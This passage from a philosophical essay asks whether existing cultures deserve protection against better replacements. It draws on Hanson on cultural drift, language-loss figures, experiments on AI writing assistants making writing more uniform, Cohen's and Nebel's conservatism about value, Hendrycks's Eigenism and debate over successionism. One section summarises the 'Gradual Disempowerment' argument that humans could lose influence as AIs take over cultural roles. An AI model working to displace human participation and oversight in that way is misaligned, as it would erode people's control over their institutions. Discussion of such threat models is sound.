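His argument depends on a difference between features that one person can change and features that people have to share. Anyone can try a new phone or a new way of running a shop, and others copy what works, but nobody can change a whole society's marriage customs or laws alone. The main test of shared features is whether societies with them do better than those without, which requires many different societies and real consequences for failure.

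Hanson says in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that most people in 1700 lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand members. War, famine and disease kept them near the edge of survival, so a village that adopted a harmful custom was soon replaced by its neighbours. The economy grew very slowly, and people tried to live as their parents had.

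In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares recent cultural change to driving faster on a more winding road with worse steering. Nation-builders have merged villages into one or two hundred national cultures, and the world's elites have converged on a single way of life. Wealth and peace allow cultures with bad customs to survive. He estimates that faster economic growth makes circumstances change about fifty times as quickly. Activists and youth movements also deliberately change customs, for reasons that have little to do with what helps a society last.

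He accepts that variety has grown in food, clothes and entertainment, but he thinks it hides uniformity in what matters for survival. Star Trek and Star Wars fans, for example, go to different conventions but otherwise live in much the same way. This qualifies his earlier point about large economies, because the number of ways of bringing up children can fall even while the number of kinds of music reaches a new high.

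Hanson judges cultural traits by whether they are adaptive, not by the worth of present values, and his clearest example of a maladaptive trait is low fertility. To people who don't care whether their way of life is adaptive, he replies that lineages with maladaptive ways disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This instrumental argument doesn't settle what is worth achieving, and it would support replacing any custom that made a lineage less likely to last, however much people loved it.

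Hanson told Ivan that he values open intellectual inquiry more than anything else in present culture, and he expects it to suffer if insular groups with large families take over. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling about every twenty years. Hanson puts the Amish at 400,000. At that rate, the Amish would number about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. He thinks we can probably save only a few of the things we care about, and only by packaging them with something adaptive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* raises the possibility that this reasoning is circular, since Hanson counts a wish to keep sacred things in defiance of selection as part of what makes a culture maladaptive. His advice about packaging avoids this problem for features that some growing group would accept, but it can't help preserve features that no such group would accept.

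Readers on Overcoming Bias doubted that anyone can extend Amish growth over three centuries, and some argued that the Amish depend on the society around them. Hanson answered that he had called it a "straightforward projection" to show how naive it was, although he still thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario. Another reader pointed out that ideas can spread or decline without anyone dying or having fewer children, as when slavery lost support. On Memetics (2024), a blog about cultural evolution, goes further and attributes falling birth rates to intense selection among ideas. It therefore objects to the word "drift", which biologists use for change without selection. It argues that ideas passed between unrelated people can do well by diverting time and money from raising children to spreading the ideas.

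If this is right, "adaptive" can mean either that a cultural feature helps the people who hold it have more children or that it spreads well. A feature may lower its holders' fertility and still spread very well, as long as there are other people to adopt it from them. Birth rates alone therefore poorly predict which parts of present culture will last.

Bostrom and Hanson may both be right, but about different periods. While people are rich and cultures rarely fail, customs can change or disappear for no good reason. If copied minds push wages back down to subsistence, competition may eliminate customs that cost more than they earn.

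### Languages that children no longer learn

Language loss is the best-documented case of cultural features disappearing now. The 2025 edition of *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,159 living ones and classes about 44% as endangered, which roughly means that parents have begun to pass on a more dominant language instead. Linguists compiling the Catalogue of Endangered Languages found that about one language dies every three months, a slower rate than the one every two weeks that campaigners often cite.

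The rate of language loss will probably rise, because many languages have only elderly speakers. Bromham and colleagues, in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2022), analysed 6,511 languages and 51 possible influences on them, such as population and education policy. They estimate that without intervention the rate could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month, and that more than 1,500 languages, over a fifth of the present total, could disappear by the end of the century.

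These losses are much faster than the decline in the illustration because the disadvantage is much greater than 1%. If a language has 10,000 speakers, the population is stable, and only one child in ten learns the language in each generation, it will have 100 speakers after two generations. This can happen without anyone having fewer children.

Bromham and colleagues found that contact with other languages did not by itself predict endangerment. Languages were in more danger where there were more roads and where people spent more years at school. These are correlations, but they fit stories like that of Misael, who moved to a river port for its school. Roads and schools bring things that people want, and the loss of the language is a side effect, which makes it harder to see technology simply as an enemy.

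In many real cases, the grandchildren choose less freely than in Case A. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a professor of Catalan philology who accuses the French state of leaving grandparents and grandchildren with different languages, and the grandchildren ashamed of the old one. Figures for language loss show how quickly a feature can disappear once families stop passing it on, but they don't separate losses caused by free choice from those caused by pressure and contempt. The projections also extend trends that began long before chatbots, so they can't show how AI will affect small languages. AI translation might make it easier to get by in a small language, or cheap entertainment in large languages might make children less willing to learn one.

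### Whether AI assistance makes expression more uniform

Experiments on writing give more direct evidence about AI. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people, about half in India and half in the United States, to write short pieces on cultural topics such as their favourite food or festival. Half of each group wrote alone, and half had an AI tool that offered to complete their sentences. The tool made essays from the two countries more alike, mainly because the Indian writers moved towards American styles. It tended to suggest pizza as a food and Christmas as a holiday. Indians kept 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, but the Indians had to correct them more often, so the tool saved them less time.

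AI help can also make people's writing more alike when they aren't writing about their own culture. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with no help and others with one or up to five ideas from GPT-4. The 600 other people who judged the stories rated those by writers who could get five ideas 8.1% more novel than those written without help. But on a measure that compares meanings, stories by writers with access to one idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than unassisted stories were. This resembles Bostrom's free-rider problem on a very small scale, because each writer had a reason to accept the help, but together they produced a narrower collection.

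Whether writing with a language model makes people's essays more alike depends on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Most of the added similarity came from the model's words, while the words people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, extra training made models' imitations of different countries harder to tell apart. Uniformity may therefore come partly from how companies train models, which they could change.

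One large experiment found the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people from over 40 countries example ideas, some from ChatGPT and others from earlier participants, before asking for their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, individual ideas were no more creative, but the collection as a whole was more diverse. The results might differ because these participants saw AI ideas only as examples, whereas a sentence-completion tool offers text that a writer can accept with a keystroke, but the tasks differed in other ways too.

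A tool's effect matters more for culture if it lasts after people stop using the tool. *When ChatGPT is Gone* (Liu et al., 2024) followed 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. All of them were then tested without it on the seventh day and again about a month later. The ChatGPT users had lost their advantage in creativity, but their answers were still more alike than those of the students who had never used it. The sample was small, but if other researchers find the same in larger groups, it would suggest that people can absorb a model's habits as well as borrow its text.

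All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may produce different results. The tasks also took minutes or days, and none of the experiments recorded anyone giving up a cultural feature. An Indian who writes a generic, touristic description of Diwali still celebrates the festival. Her grandchildren might learn about it mainly from such descriptions, and something might then be lost, but an essay experiment can't show whether that will happen. Similarity also doesn't measure value, since a hundred varied stories may all be dull. The experiments support the claim that a widely used tool can make many people's expression more similar, but they provide very little evidence about whether people would let a whole art die out.

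### Culture without human participants

So far, culture has depended on people to make it, choose among its products and pass them on. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence has given humans much of their influence over their institutions. Economies, states and cultures have had to serve people tolerably well because they couldn't run without human participation. If AIs gradually take over the necessary roles, people could lose that influence even if no AI seizes power or means them harm.

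AIs can already write songs, recommend what to listen to, and keep people company in conversation. Kulveit and colleagues think this could change which cultural features spread. A movement that persuades all its followers to starve themselves dies out with them, and a song that nobody can bear to hear doesn't spread. Human needs and tastes have always limited culture in this way, though loosely enough to allow many harmful customs. But if AIs made the songs, selected them and learned from them, a style could spread from AI to AI even if no human liked it. Culture would also change faster, and people would have less time to notice what was harming them.

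This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has tested it over the long run. The writing experiments support only its first step, that AIs can influence what people produce. In those experiments, people still chose the topic, accepted or rejected each suggestion, and judged the results. The argument works only if AIs also become the audience, or at least decide what the audience gets. Recommendation systems already do some of that, but companies judge them by whether people keep watching or listening, so human taste still counts, even if it is people's impulses rather than their considered preferences.

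A culture that AIs made for one another also wouldn't have to displace the human one. People might keep making their own culture as a small part of a much larger world, as in the second kind of outcompeting that Bostrom describes. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an economic reason why they might. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that human involvement is part of what the buyer wants. Even if a robot could play a concerto perfectly, some listeners would still pay to hear a person play it.

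Those listeners would be providing the subsidy from the illustration, without a world government to organise it. The subsidy would last as long as they still wanted the concerts and had the money to pay for them. The concerts could continue even if the listeners' share of the world's wealth fell to almost nothing, provided they could still pay for the hall and the players.

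## Whether existing things deserve protection against better replacements

Listeners who pay for human concerts are choosing what they enjoy more. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, argued that people also have a reason to keep a valuable thing when they would get more value by giving it up. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes this attitude, existing-value conservatism, as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". If he is right, and his point applies to music and languages as well as to paintings, a culture could have a claim to continue even if a better one could replace it.

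### Cohen's argument

Cohen gives three grounds for the bias. A thing has *particular value* when someone values it as the particular valuable thing it is, not only for the amount or kind of value in it. It has *personal value* because of its relation to someone, like a chipped mug that belonged to her father. He also thinks people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them. Acceptance fits culture awkwardly because people made all of it, although every child receives a first language without choosing it. Personal value gives people a reason to be loyal to their own culture. Only particular value would give outsiders a reason to keep a culture they have no tie to, and Cohen spends most of the essay on it.

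He starts from what it means to cherish something. A buyer can say that he will value his new car until a better one comes along, but he can't decide to cherish it until a better one comes along, because that wouldn't be cherishing it. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Anything with final value is worth cherishing.
2. Nobody regards a thing as worth cherishing unless they see a reason to regret its destruction as such.
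3. People who care only about how much value there is never see such a reason, because a replacement that is at least as good makes up for the loss.
4. So it is right to care about existing valuable things themselves, and to be biased towards keeping them.

*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), an article about the essay, states the resulting principle precisely: for some valuable things *x*, there is a reason to preserve *x* even if people could replace it with a more valuable *y*. The principle doesn't cover everything valuable, and the reason is only pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it.

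Cohen's own example is a fine statue that somebody destroys in order to make a slightly better one. Suppose the old statue is worth 100 units and a sculptor offers to melt it down and cast one worth 105. Someone who wants as much value as possible should accept. To show what Cohen would do, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, writes Δ(*x*) for the extra weight that *x* gets because it exists. People should then replace *x* with *y* only if

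*v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*) > Δ(*x*),

where *v* is value apart from that extra weight. If Δ is 10 for the old statue, its owner should refuse the statue worth 105 but accept one worth 112. Refusing costs 5 units. Cohen admitted this cost, writing that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

He didn't say how large Δ should be. In a passage quoted by Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, he asks readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with other truths. That makes the principle hard to refute but hard to use, since a tiny Δ would protect almost nothing.

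Bader shows that the extra weight also has odd effects, such as requiring the owner to keep a statue she chose by mistake. Suppose she can choose between new statues worth 105 and 112. She should take the one worth 112, but by mistake she takes the one worth 105. That statue now exists and gets its own extra 10, which brings it to 115, so she should refuse to exchange it for the better one.

Gradual change raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a tradition could improve by 5 units in each of ten generations. A single change worth 50 would pass the test easily, but each step would fail it, so people who looked only one generation ahead would never make any of them. Cohen's defenders could answer that a tradition which improves in small steps is still the same tradition, so nothing is being replaced. But then they also couldn't object to Case B if music turned into the new arts slowly enough.

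### Nebel's three versions

The philosopher Jacob Nebel agrees with Cohen that it is a mistake to care only about the value in things. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), he distinguishes three principles that might explain why. He thinks the least plausible is Cohen's own, which he calls *existential conservatism* and takes to cover every existing thing that has final value.

Nebel thinks that caring about something for its own sake doesn't require refusing to replace it. If you drop a ten-dollar bill and find another, you have nothing to regret, because money is only a means. Suppose instead that you own one of Princess Diana's dresses, value it for its own sake because it was hers, and lose it while acquiring another of her dresses. It isn't obvious that you have much more to regret than you did with the money, even though you didn't value the dress only as a means.

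Existential conservatism also protects too much. Nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to one pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. The view also wrongly favors a replacement over a lost original. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Nebel imagines that we find a fake of some merit by the medieval philosopher Averroes and could exchange it for the real book. He thinks we should, but existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the fake and no reason to recover the original.

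This last problem is serious for cultures. Suppose a colonial government bans a people's harvest dances and teaches their children quadrilles, which the children come to dance well. The quadrilles now exist and have value, so existential conservatism supports keeping them, and anyone who wants the old dances back needs a different principle.

*Attitudinal conservatism*, which Nebel attributes to Scheffler, holds that we have reason to preserve a valuable thing if we value it. Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves attachment, and that people can become attached only to what they know. Existing things therefore have an advantage over replacements that don't exist yet, which nobody can know. The view also explains the exceptions, since people aren't attached to passing sensations in the same way, and they enjoy a chalk drawing on the pavement partly because it will wash away. The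 colonised dancers may still love their old dances but not quadrilles, which on this view would give them reason to preserve the old dances.

But Nebel thinks it would be wrong to let opera or Slavic literature disappear if he could easily prevent it, even though he doesn't value either. One possible reason is that their loss would harm the people who do value them, but that reason wouldn't apply to a great work of art that nobody currently appreciates, or a wilderness that nobody has visited.

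A further problem for culture is that people's attachment to a feature usually fades before the feature disappears. In Case A, the last speakers have a reason to preserve their language, but grandchildren who never cared for it have no such reason of their own. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases a similar reason on the pain of severing an attachment. Slow change severs few attachments, because a grandmother can keep her language until she dies while her grandchildren grow up attached to another. This reason is therefore weakest against gentle replacements like those in Cases A and B.

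Nebel prefers a third principle, *object-affecting conservatism*. Some things have what he calls *status-value*, meaning that they are worth caring about for their own sake, as people are. If such a thing exists, we have reason to preserve it when and because that would be good for it, even if something no less worth caring about could replace it. The bias towards existing things comes from a view many philosophers hold, that coming into existence is not better for someone than never existing. On this view, failing to create a person is not bad for anybody, whereas destroying an existing person is bad for her.

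This principle is meant to avoid the earlier problems. Preserving a sandcastle forever might do it no good. Nothing is good for a pleasure itself, though the pleasure is good for the person who feels it. Averroes's fake is less worth caring about than Aristotle's original. The principle can also protect a neglected masterpiece, since it doesn't require anyone to be attached to the work.

Nebel's principle can protect a culture only if things can go well or badly for the culture itself. Nebel is inclined to think that plants, artworks and friendships have a good of their own, but he doesn't insist on it. Minsky's suggestion that cultures are "super-persons" would add cultures to the list. More speakers might be good for Welsh, just as water is good for a plant. But for the principle to protect Welsh, we would also have to care about the language for its own sake, apart from what it does for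 its speakers. Someone who can't do that can use the principle to protect the Welsh people but not their language.

### Whether the old thing is really worth less

People who keep an old building may just be keeping the better one. Sass makes this reply in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* on behalf of *consequentialists*, who judge actions by the total value of their consequences. History can add final value (value for its own sake), as it does to the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A consequentialist can count that value along with the building's beauty and tourist income, and demolish the building only if its replacement would have more total value. On this view, the old building gets no special protection for already existing.

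*Conservatism Reconsidered* also argues that judgements about Cohen's cases don't favour his thesis over standard views of value. It offers another case, Mirrored Histories, that does favour the thesis for people who share Cohen's attitude. A simpler pair of cases, not taken from that article, shows why mirrored cases are useful. One town has a passion play and could replace it with a puppet festival, while another has the puppet festival and could replace it with the play. If each town should keep what it has, ranking one custom above the other can't explain both verdicts. A consequentialist could still say that each custom has gained value from its years in its town.

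Sass thinks Cohen's side can answer that people sometimes have a stronger reason to preserve something than to create it. He compares an old cathedral with a theme park that would bring a town jobs and entertain its children. He gives the numbers below to illustrate a general pattern.

| | Weight of the reason to preserve it | Weight of the reason to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 98 | 90 |
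| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

A town that already has the cathedral should keep it, because the reason to keep it (98) is stronger than the reason to build the theme park (95). A town with neither should build the theme park, because the reason to build a cathedral is weaker (90). If a thing's value corresponds to the reason to create it, the first town is right to keep the less valuable thing. Sass thinks respect explains why the reason to keep something can be stronger than the reason to create it. Demolishing a war memorial to build a theme park insults the people the memorial commemorates, but choosing not to build another memorial doesn't necessarily insult anyone.

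This argument works better for monuments than for most of culture, because someone has to order the demolition of a cathedral, while a song can disappear if nobody teaches it. Replacements also acquire history. Sass considers a future cathedral that would eventually become as historically significant as the old one, and the new arts of Case B might likewise be centuries old by the time anyone compared them with music.

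Consequentialists can also accept much of what Cohen says about regret. In "Value Receptacles" (2015), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that utilitarians can value each person separately, so that a benefit to one person doesn't cancel the loss of another. Someone could value statues the same way, and regret melting the old one while still thinking it right.

It is also doubtful that everything valuable is worth cherishing in Cohen's sense. People don't wish for a different family they would get on with slightly better, but that may show only that love distorts their preferences, in a way that is good for everyone. Cohen turns this attachment into a principle, so that even impartial strangers should prefer the existing family to the better one. A utilitarian can be glad that people love their families without seeing any reason for strangers to share their preference.

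### Applying the view to culture

A statue is a particular object, so if someone melts it down, an exact copy is a different statue. A song is a pattern that people can sing in many places, stop singing for a century, and then sing again. If Cohen's principle applied to patterns, a good archive might satisfy it, since the song would still exist in some sense after its last performance. That would make the protection nearly worthless to someone who wants people to go on singing.

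The practice of singing is more like a statue, because a particular choir, with its chain of teachers and pupils, can't come back once it has ended, although others can start a new choir with the same songs. If a whole culture is a line of descent, as Patten thinks, it is also a particular thing. But the person who would miss music in Case B wants people to have music, and she can want that without caring about any particular choir.

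Nebel's discussion of pleasure offers a way to make sense of this. Someone who isn't attached to any single pleasant sensation may still be attached to a kind of sensation. He thinks that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but became better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure, the loss would be regrettable even if they felt better overall. The loss of music in Case B is similar. But because the attachment is to a kind, the case supports attitudinal conservatism more than Cohen's view, and it raises Hanson's question about which kind people are attached to.

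Case A is different because nobody destroys the language. Nebel notes that stopping a musical performance halfway may be bad for it, but prolonging it past its end would do it no good. Some cultural features arguably have a natural end too. Sailors sang shanties to keep time while they hauled ropes, so shanties had served their purpose when engines replaced sails, even if people still enjoy them. A language has no such end. According to Bader, Cohen also thought that people must sometimes actively preserve valuable things, not merely avoid destroying them. If he was right, the grandchildren would have a reason to learn the language, but their wish to live like their neighbours could outweigh it.

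Cohen's view may be less useful if cultural change is inevitable. He gave future things that will exist whatever we do the same protection as existing things. If new arts are certain to replace music, both get the same extra weight, and Bader argues that this weight then gives us no reason to regret the replacement. Bader thinks the same should hold if some replacement is certain but we can choose which one. If he is right, anyone who expects values to change whatever we do, as Hanson does, can't use Cohen's principle to regret the change. But this seems too quick. Inevitability is a better reason to stop resisting a loss than to stop regretting it, and people grieve over deaths that nobody could have prevented.

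#### Cruel features

Cohen's principle protects only things that have value, so it gives no reason to keep a custom that is simply cruel. Customs that are cruel but also produce something valuable are harder to judge. For centuries, boys in Italy were castrated before puberty to preserve their high voices. Alessandro Moreschi, who died in 1922, was the only castrato to make solo recordings. On Cohen's view, there is some reason to regret that nobody will sing like that again, but it is trivial compared with the reason not to mutilate children.

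Bader asks why existence should count in favour of good things but not against bad ones. If it did count against bad things, a custom with a value of −10 might get an extra −5 for existing, for a total of −15. Replacing it with a custom worth −12 would then look like an improvement. Once the new custom existed, it would count as −17, and a custom worth −14 would look better. Reformers who followed this rule could make life steadily worse while believing they were improving it.

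Nebel's idea of status-value gives one reason for treating good and bad things differently. Nebel says things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but the party is not worth caring about for its own sake, so what is good for it gives nobody a reason to preserve it. This doesn't require an extra penalty for evils that already exist, since people can oppose them simply because they are bad.

#### Forager cultures

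Cohen's principle would have given foragers a reason to keep their cultures when farming began. Farming eventually led to nearly everything that people now want to protect, but this doesn't refute the principle, because great enough benefits could have outweighed that reason. Farming also may not have been better at first. Many early farmers seem to have eaten worse than foragers and had more disease, and the large benefits came thousands of years later.

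We can also be glad of a change that people had good reason to resist. A woman of forty may think that she had good reason not to have a child at fifteen, and still be glad that her daughter exists. Cohen's view implies that people should regret the prospect of a replacement but welcome it, or at least stop regretting it, once it has happened. Bader regards this change of attitude as a problem for Cohen, but a similar change seems reasonable in the mother's case. It also seems reasonable to be glad of present culture and regret the lost music of the Greeks.

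### Whether the preference is a bias

People may favour existing things because of a psychological bias and invent their reasons afterwards. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord propose a way to detect *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for how things already are. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would also be bad, she should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If she can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

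Someone who thinks it would be bad for the number of living languages to fall from about 7,000 to 3,500 might deny that a rise to 14,000 would be good, because more languages would make communication harder. She would then have to explain why the present number is the best balance between variety and convenience, and it seems unlikely to be.

But most people who want to save languages want particular ones, such as Navajo and Breton, to survive. They don't believe that 7,000 is the ideal number of languages, and inventing two new ones would not make up for losing those two. Cohen said in a footnote that the caveats in Bostrom and Ord's article rule out using it against him. Bostrom and Ord ask whether a change would have good consequences overall, and Cohen accepts that replacing valuable things often does.

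Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is harder to answer. In their example, a chemical in the water threatens to lower people's intelligence, so people use a therapy that raises it by enough to compensate. The chemical later disappears. If people should keep the therapy, and so end up more intelligent than they were at the start, it is hard to see why they should have refused the same improvement before the chemical appeared, except to avoid the drawbacks of the transition itself.

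The test can also apply to music. Suppose a throat disease prevents everyone in a country from singing for fifty years. People develop an art of gesture and come to think it better than singing. Then the disease disappears, and they have time for only one art. If they should keep gesture, Bostrom and Ord could say that refusing to give up singing for gesture before the disease would have been mere bias.

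Cohen can answer that they should have kept singing earlier and should keep gesture now, because each existed at the time. That is consistent, but a person who favoured whatever was current would give the same answers. Someone who would bring singing back, as Nebel would recover Aristotle's lost book, passes the test more convincingly, because she favours singing whether or not it is current.

### Experiments on existence and age

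In experiments, people have treated existence as a sign of quality. Scott Eidelman and colleagues report five studies in *The Existence Bias* (2009). Participants rated an existing state of affairs more favourably than an alternative. When they imagined an event happening, they thought it more likely and then judged it more favourably. They also found a shape more attractive when the researchers described it as common.

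In *Longer Is Better* (2010), Eidelman and colleagues found that age has a similar effect. Students preferred an existing university requirement to an alternative, especially if they believed the requirement was old. People also rated acupuncture, a work of art and even a food more highly when they were led to believe it was older. The researchers designed the studies to rule out familiarity and reasonable inference as explanations. If they succeeded, some of people's respect for old traditions probably comes from a mental shortcut.

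A 1989 experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch suggests that the preference also appears where Cohen's principle can't justify it. Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About nine in ten of each group kept what they had, although a third group, given a free choice between the two, divided almost evenly. An ordinary mug has no final value that would make it worth cherishing. The students may have been reacting to owning the item rather than to its already existing, but the pattern is the same as in the two towns with their play and their puppets.

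In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert used surveys from at least 60 countries to test whether people see decline where there is none. People had been saying for at least 70 years that others were becoming less kind and honest. But when surveys asked them how those around them were behaving at the time, their answers stayed about the same from year to year. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and that bad memories fade or soften faster than good ones, so the past seems better than it was.

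If people imagine moral decline, they may also underestimate the cultures that replace their own, though the surveys measured everyday morality and not art or language. Eidelman's experiments give another reason to doubt people's comparisons of old and new. Cohen doesn't rely on such comparisons, since he grants that the new thing may be better. But he does rely on people's reluctance to melt the statue, and a bias towards existing things could cause that reluctance whether or not it is justified.

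Nebel had already answered the charge of irrationality. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism About Value* (2015) argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. On one theory, rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with each other. Someone who cares about keeping what already exists can consistently prefer to keep the play in one town and the puppets in the other. A more demanding theory also requires preferences to respond to real reasons. If Cohen is right about existing things, her preference meets that requirement too.

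This shows that a status quo preference doesn't have to be a mistake, but not that Cohen is right, because someone who always preferred the newest thing could be just as consistent. Cohen's principle needs support from cases that bias is unlikely to explain. Nebel's restoration cases are some of the best, because people in them favour a lost original over what they have now. But these cases support loyalty to particular things that people have reason to care about, rather than to whatever exists.

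### Eigenism and irreplaceable contributions

A recent theory by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gives extra weight to existing patterns by a different route. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the idea that personal identity comes in degrees. A person's pattern of memories, values and relationships is densest in herself, but some of it also exists in her family and friends. He argues that rational concern should come in degrees as well, and that an agent should try to maximise

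*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the well-being of each individual *i*, and *c*(*i*) is the share of the agent's pattern that *i* carries. A community can have a pattern too, made up of such things as its laws, history and shared memories.

Hendrycks recommends measuring these shares by dividing the credit for each piece of the pattern among everyone who carries it. If fifty people know a story, each gets one-fiftieth of the credit, and if only one person knows it, she gets all of it. He compares this to shredding the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, where losing the first 999 is no catastrophe but losing the final copy destroys the play.

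This seems to suit endangered languages, but each of fifty equally happy speakers contributes only 1/50 of the credit for their language, so together they contribute as much as one speaker with the same well-being would alone. The language could shrink from fifty speakers to one without any immediate loss. A planner who looked ahead would want more speakers as insurance, and Hendrycks expects sensible planners to guard anything irreplaceable. But someone who loves a language usually wants people to hold conversations in it, which a single speaker can't do.

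An optional refinement gives more protection to irreplaceable individuals, such as Hendrycks's example of the last living speaker of a language. It protects her well-being, but she could live comfortably without anyone learning the language from her.

Hendrycks also argues that dividing the credit prevents AIs from replacing humanity. Hendrycks imagines adding *M* barely happy strangers, such as mass-produced AIs, to a community of *N* flourishing members. The newcomers share only generic features with the community. If those features make up a fraction *g* of its pattern, the change in the community's total from this overlap is about

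Δ*S* ≈ *M*/(*N* + *M*) × *g* × (*w*(new) − *w*(old)).

The result is negative only because the AIs are less happy than the humans and take some of the credit from them. If the AIs were happier, the same formula would make adding them an improvement. The dispute about culture is mainly about successors at least as good as us, so this argument leaves out the cases that matter most.

The theory does make complete replacement harder to justify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that present people carry the whole pattern and have an average well-being of 5, for a score of 5. Successors that inherited 40% of the pattern would need an average well-being above 12.5 to score higher, because 0.4 × 12.5 = 5. If they inherited 90%, they would need an average above about 5.6. Successors that felt nothing would score zero however much they inherited, so unconscious AIs in Case C would add nothing by continuing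 our music.

These results depend on using the present community's pattern as the standard. A community of foragers could have rejected us by using its own pattern, and our successors could use theirs to reject a return to our culture. Hendrycks says that dividing the credit is not essential to eigenism, and that giving everyone equal weight would turn the formula into utilitarianism. The formula alone therefore can't show that existing patterns deserve extra weight.

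Hendrycks gives a separate argument for using a community's own standard. He imagines a mayor of Chicago who sells the city's parks to run a supercomputer that feels far more intense pleasure than any human. He thinks this would betray the residents, because a mayor's job is to look after the community that already exists. It probably would, but the parks are for the residents to use, so the mayor would wrong them even if there were nothing special about Chicago's culture. His argument from identity avoids this problem. If part of a person's pattern continues in her culture, she has some reason to care what happens to it, but only because the culture is partly hers. Someone with no connection to the culture would have no such reason, however long it had existed.

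## Whether we may favour a culture because it is ours

A father can pay for his daughter's piano lessons because she is his daughter, without thinking that she plays better than the boy next door. Reasons of partiality come from a person's relation to something, like the reason to keep a mug that has what Cohen called personal value, and they remain even if somebody else's child or mug is just as good. But if the father says that his daughter is the best pianist in town, he is making a claim of superior value, which a stranger can check and may find to be false.

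People can accept that their culture has no special value and still favour it. A woman from Lisbon can accept that fado is no better than the music before it or the music that will follow it, and still want her grandchildren to sing it. She disagrees with Hanson only if he means that nobody is entitled to favour their own culture, and that doesn't follow from cultures having equal value. Similarly, a father may spend his money on his own child even if all the children in the town matter equally.

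His reason doesn't apply to his neighbours, though. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery, discussing her essay *Why I am not a successionist* with readers, said it would be weird to tell someone else to prefer her family to his own. She expected that other people, like her, would want the right to prefer their own families. Likewise, a Finn who has never heard fado may have a reason to let the Portuguese keep it, and perhaps to help them, but that reason concerns the Portuguese and not the music. If nobody were attached to fado any more, partiality would give nobody a reason to sing it.

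A person can be partial to the human species, to a culture, or to both. Someone who cares only about the species will regret Case C, where our music continues without humans, while someone who cares only about the music will regret Case B, where humans continue without it. Most defenders of partiality have written about the species, and their arguments don't always apply to culture.

### Loyalty to the species

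Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the species in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He was answering philosophers such as Peter Singer, who call the preference for humans *speciesism* and compare it to racism. Williams thought that the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. He didn't claim that humans matter more to the universe than other creatures do, and people who favour humans needn't believe it either.

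Williams imagined benevolent aliens who study us fairly and conclude that things would go better if they managed our affairs or even removed us. He asked anyone tempted to agree with them, "Which side are you on?" He thought a person could side with the humans out of loyalty, without finding a mistake in the aliens' reasoning, and compared this to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group.

But the example gets much of its force from the threat to remove people, which would be wrong anyway. Suppose the aliens only open concert halls, and their music is so good that within a century hardly anyone plays ours. There would be no side to fight on, because humans would be giving up human music for music they enjoy. Someone might keep playing the piano out of loyalty, but he couldn't accuse his neighbours of betraying humanity by going to the aliens' concerts.

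For the same reason, loyalty to the species gives nobody an objection to Case B, in which the people who drop our music are human. Only something like the cultural loyalty in Williams's comparison would support one. In Case C, a person loyal only to the songs may be content if the AIs know all of them, but a person loyal to humans still loses everything he was loyal to.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), a book against radically enhancing human beings, the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends *species-relativism*, the view that experiences which members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another. A dog isn't wrong to enjoy rolling in fox droppings, but a person who doesn't do it isn't missing anything. On this view, humans can reasonably refuse to become posthumans, even if posthumans would be right to like their own lives.

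If Agar is right, successionists can't show that we should make way for AIs just by listing the wonderful experiences AIs would have, because those experiences may be worth little to us. The AIs' music in Case C would be an example. The view is less useful in Case B, because the new arts also belong to humans, and species-relativism doesn't rank one human art above another. If those people had redesigned their brains to enjoy the new arts, they might count as another species, and Agar could then treat them much like the AIs.

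It is unclear why the boundary between species should matter so much. Biologists often define a species by which animals can breed with one another, which seems to have little to do with music. Music may have less value for a human who hears it all as noise than for an AI that loved it.

### Descent and endorsement

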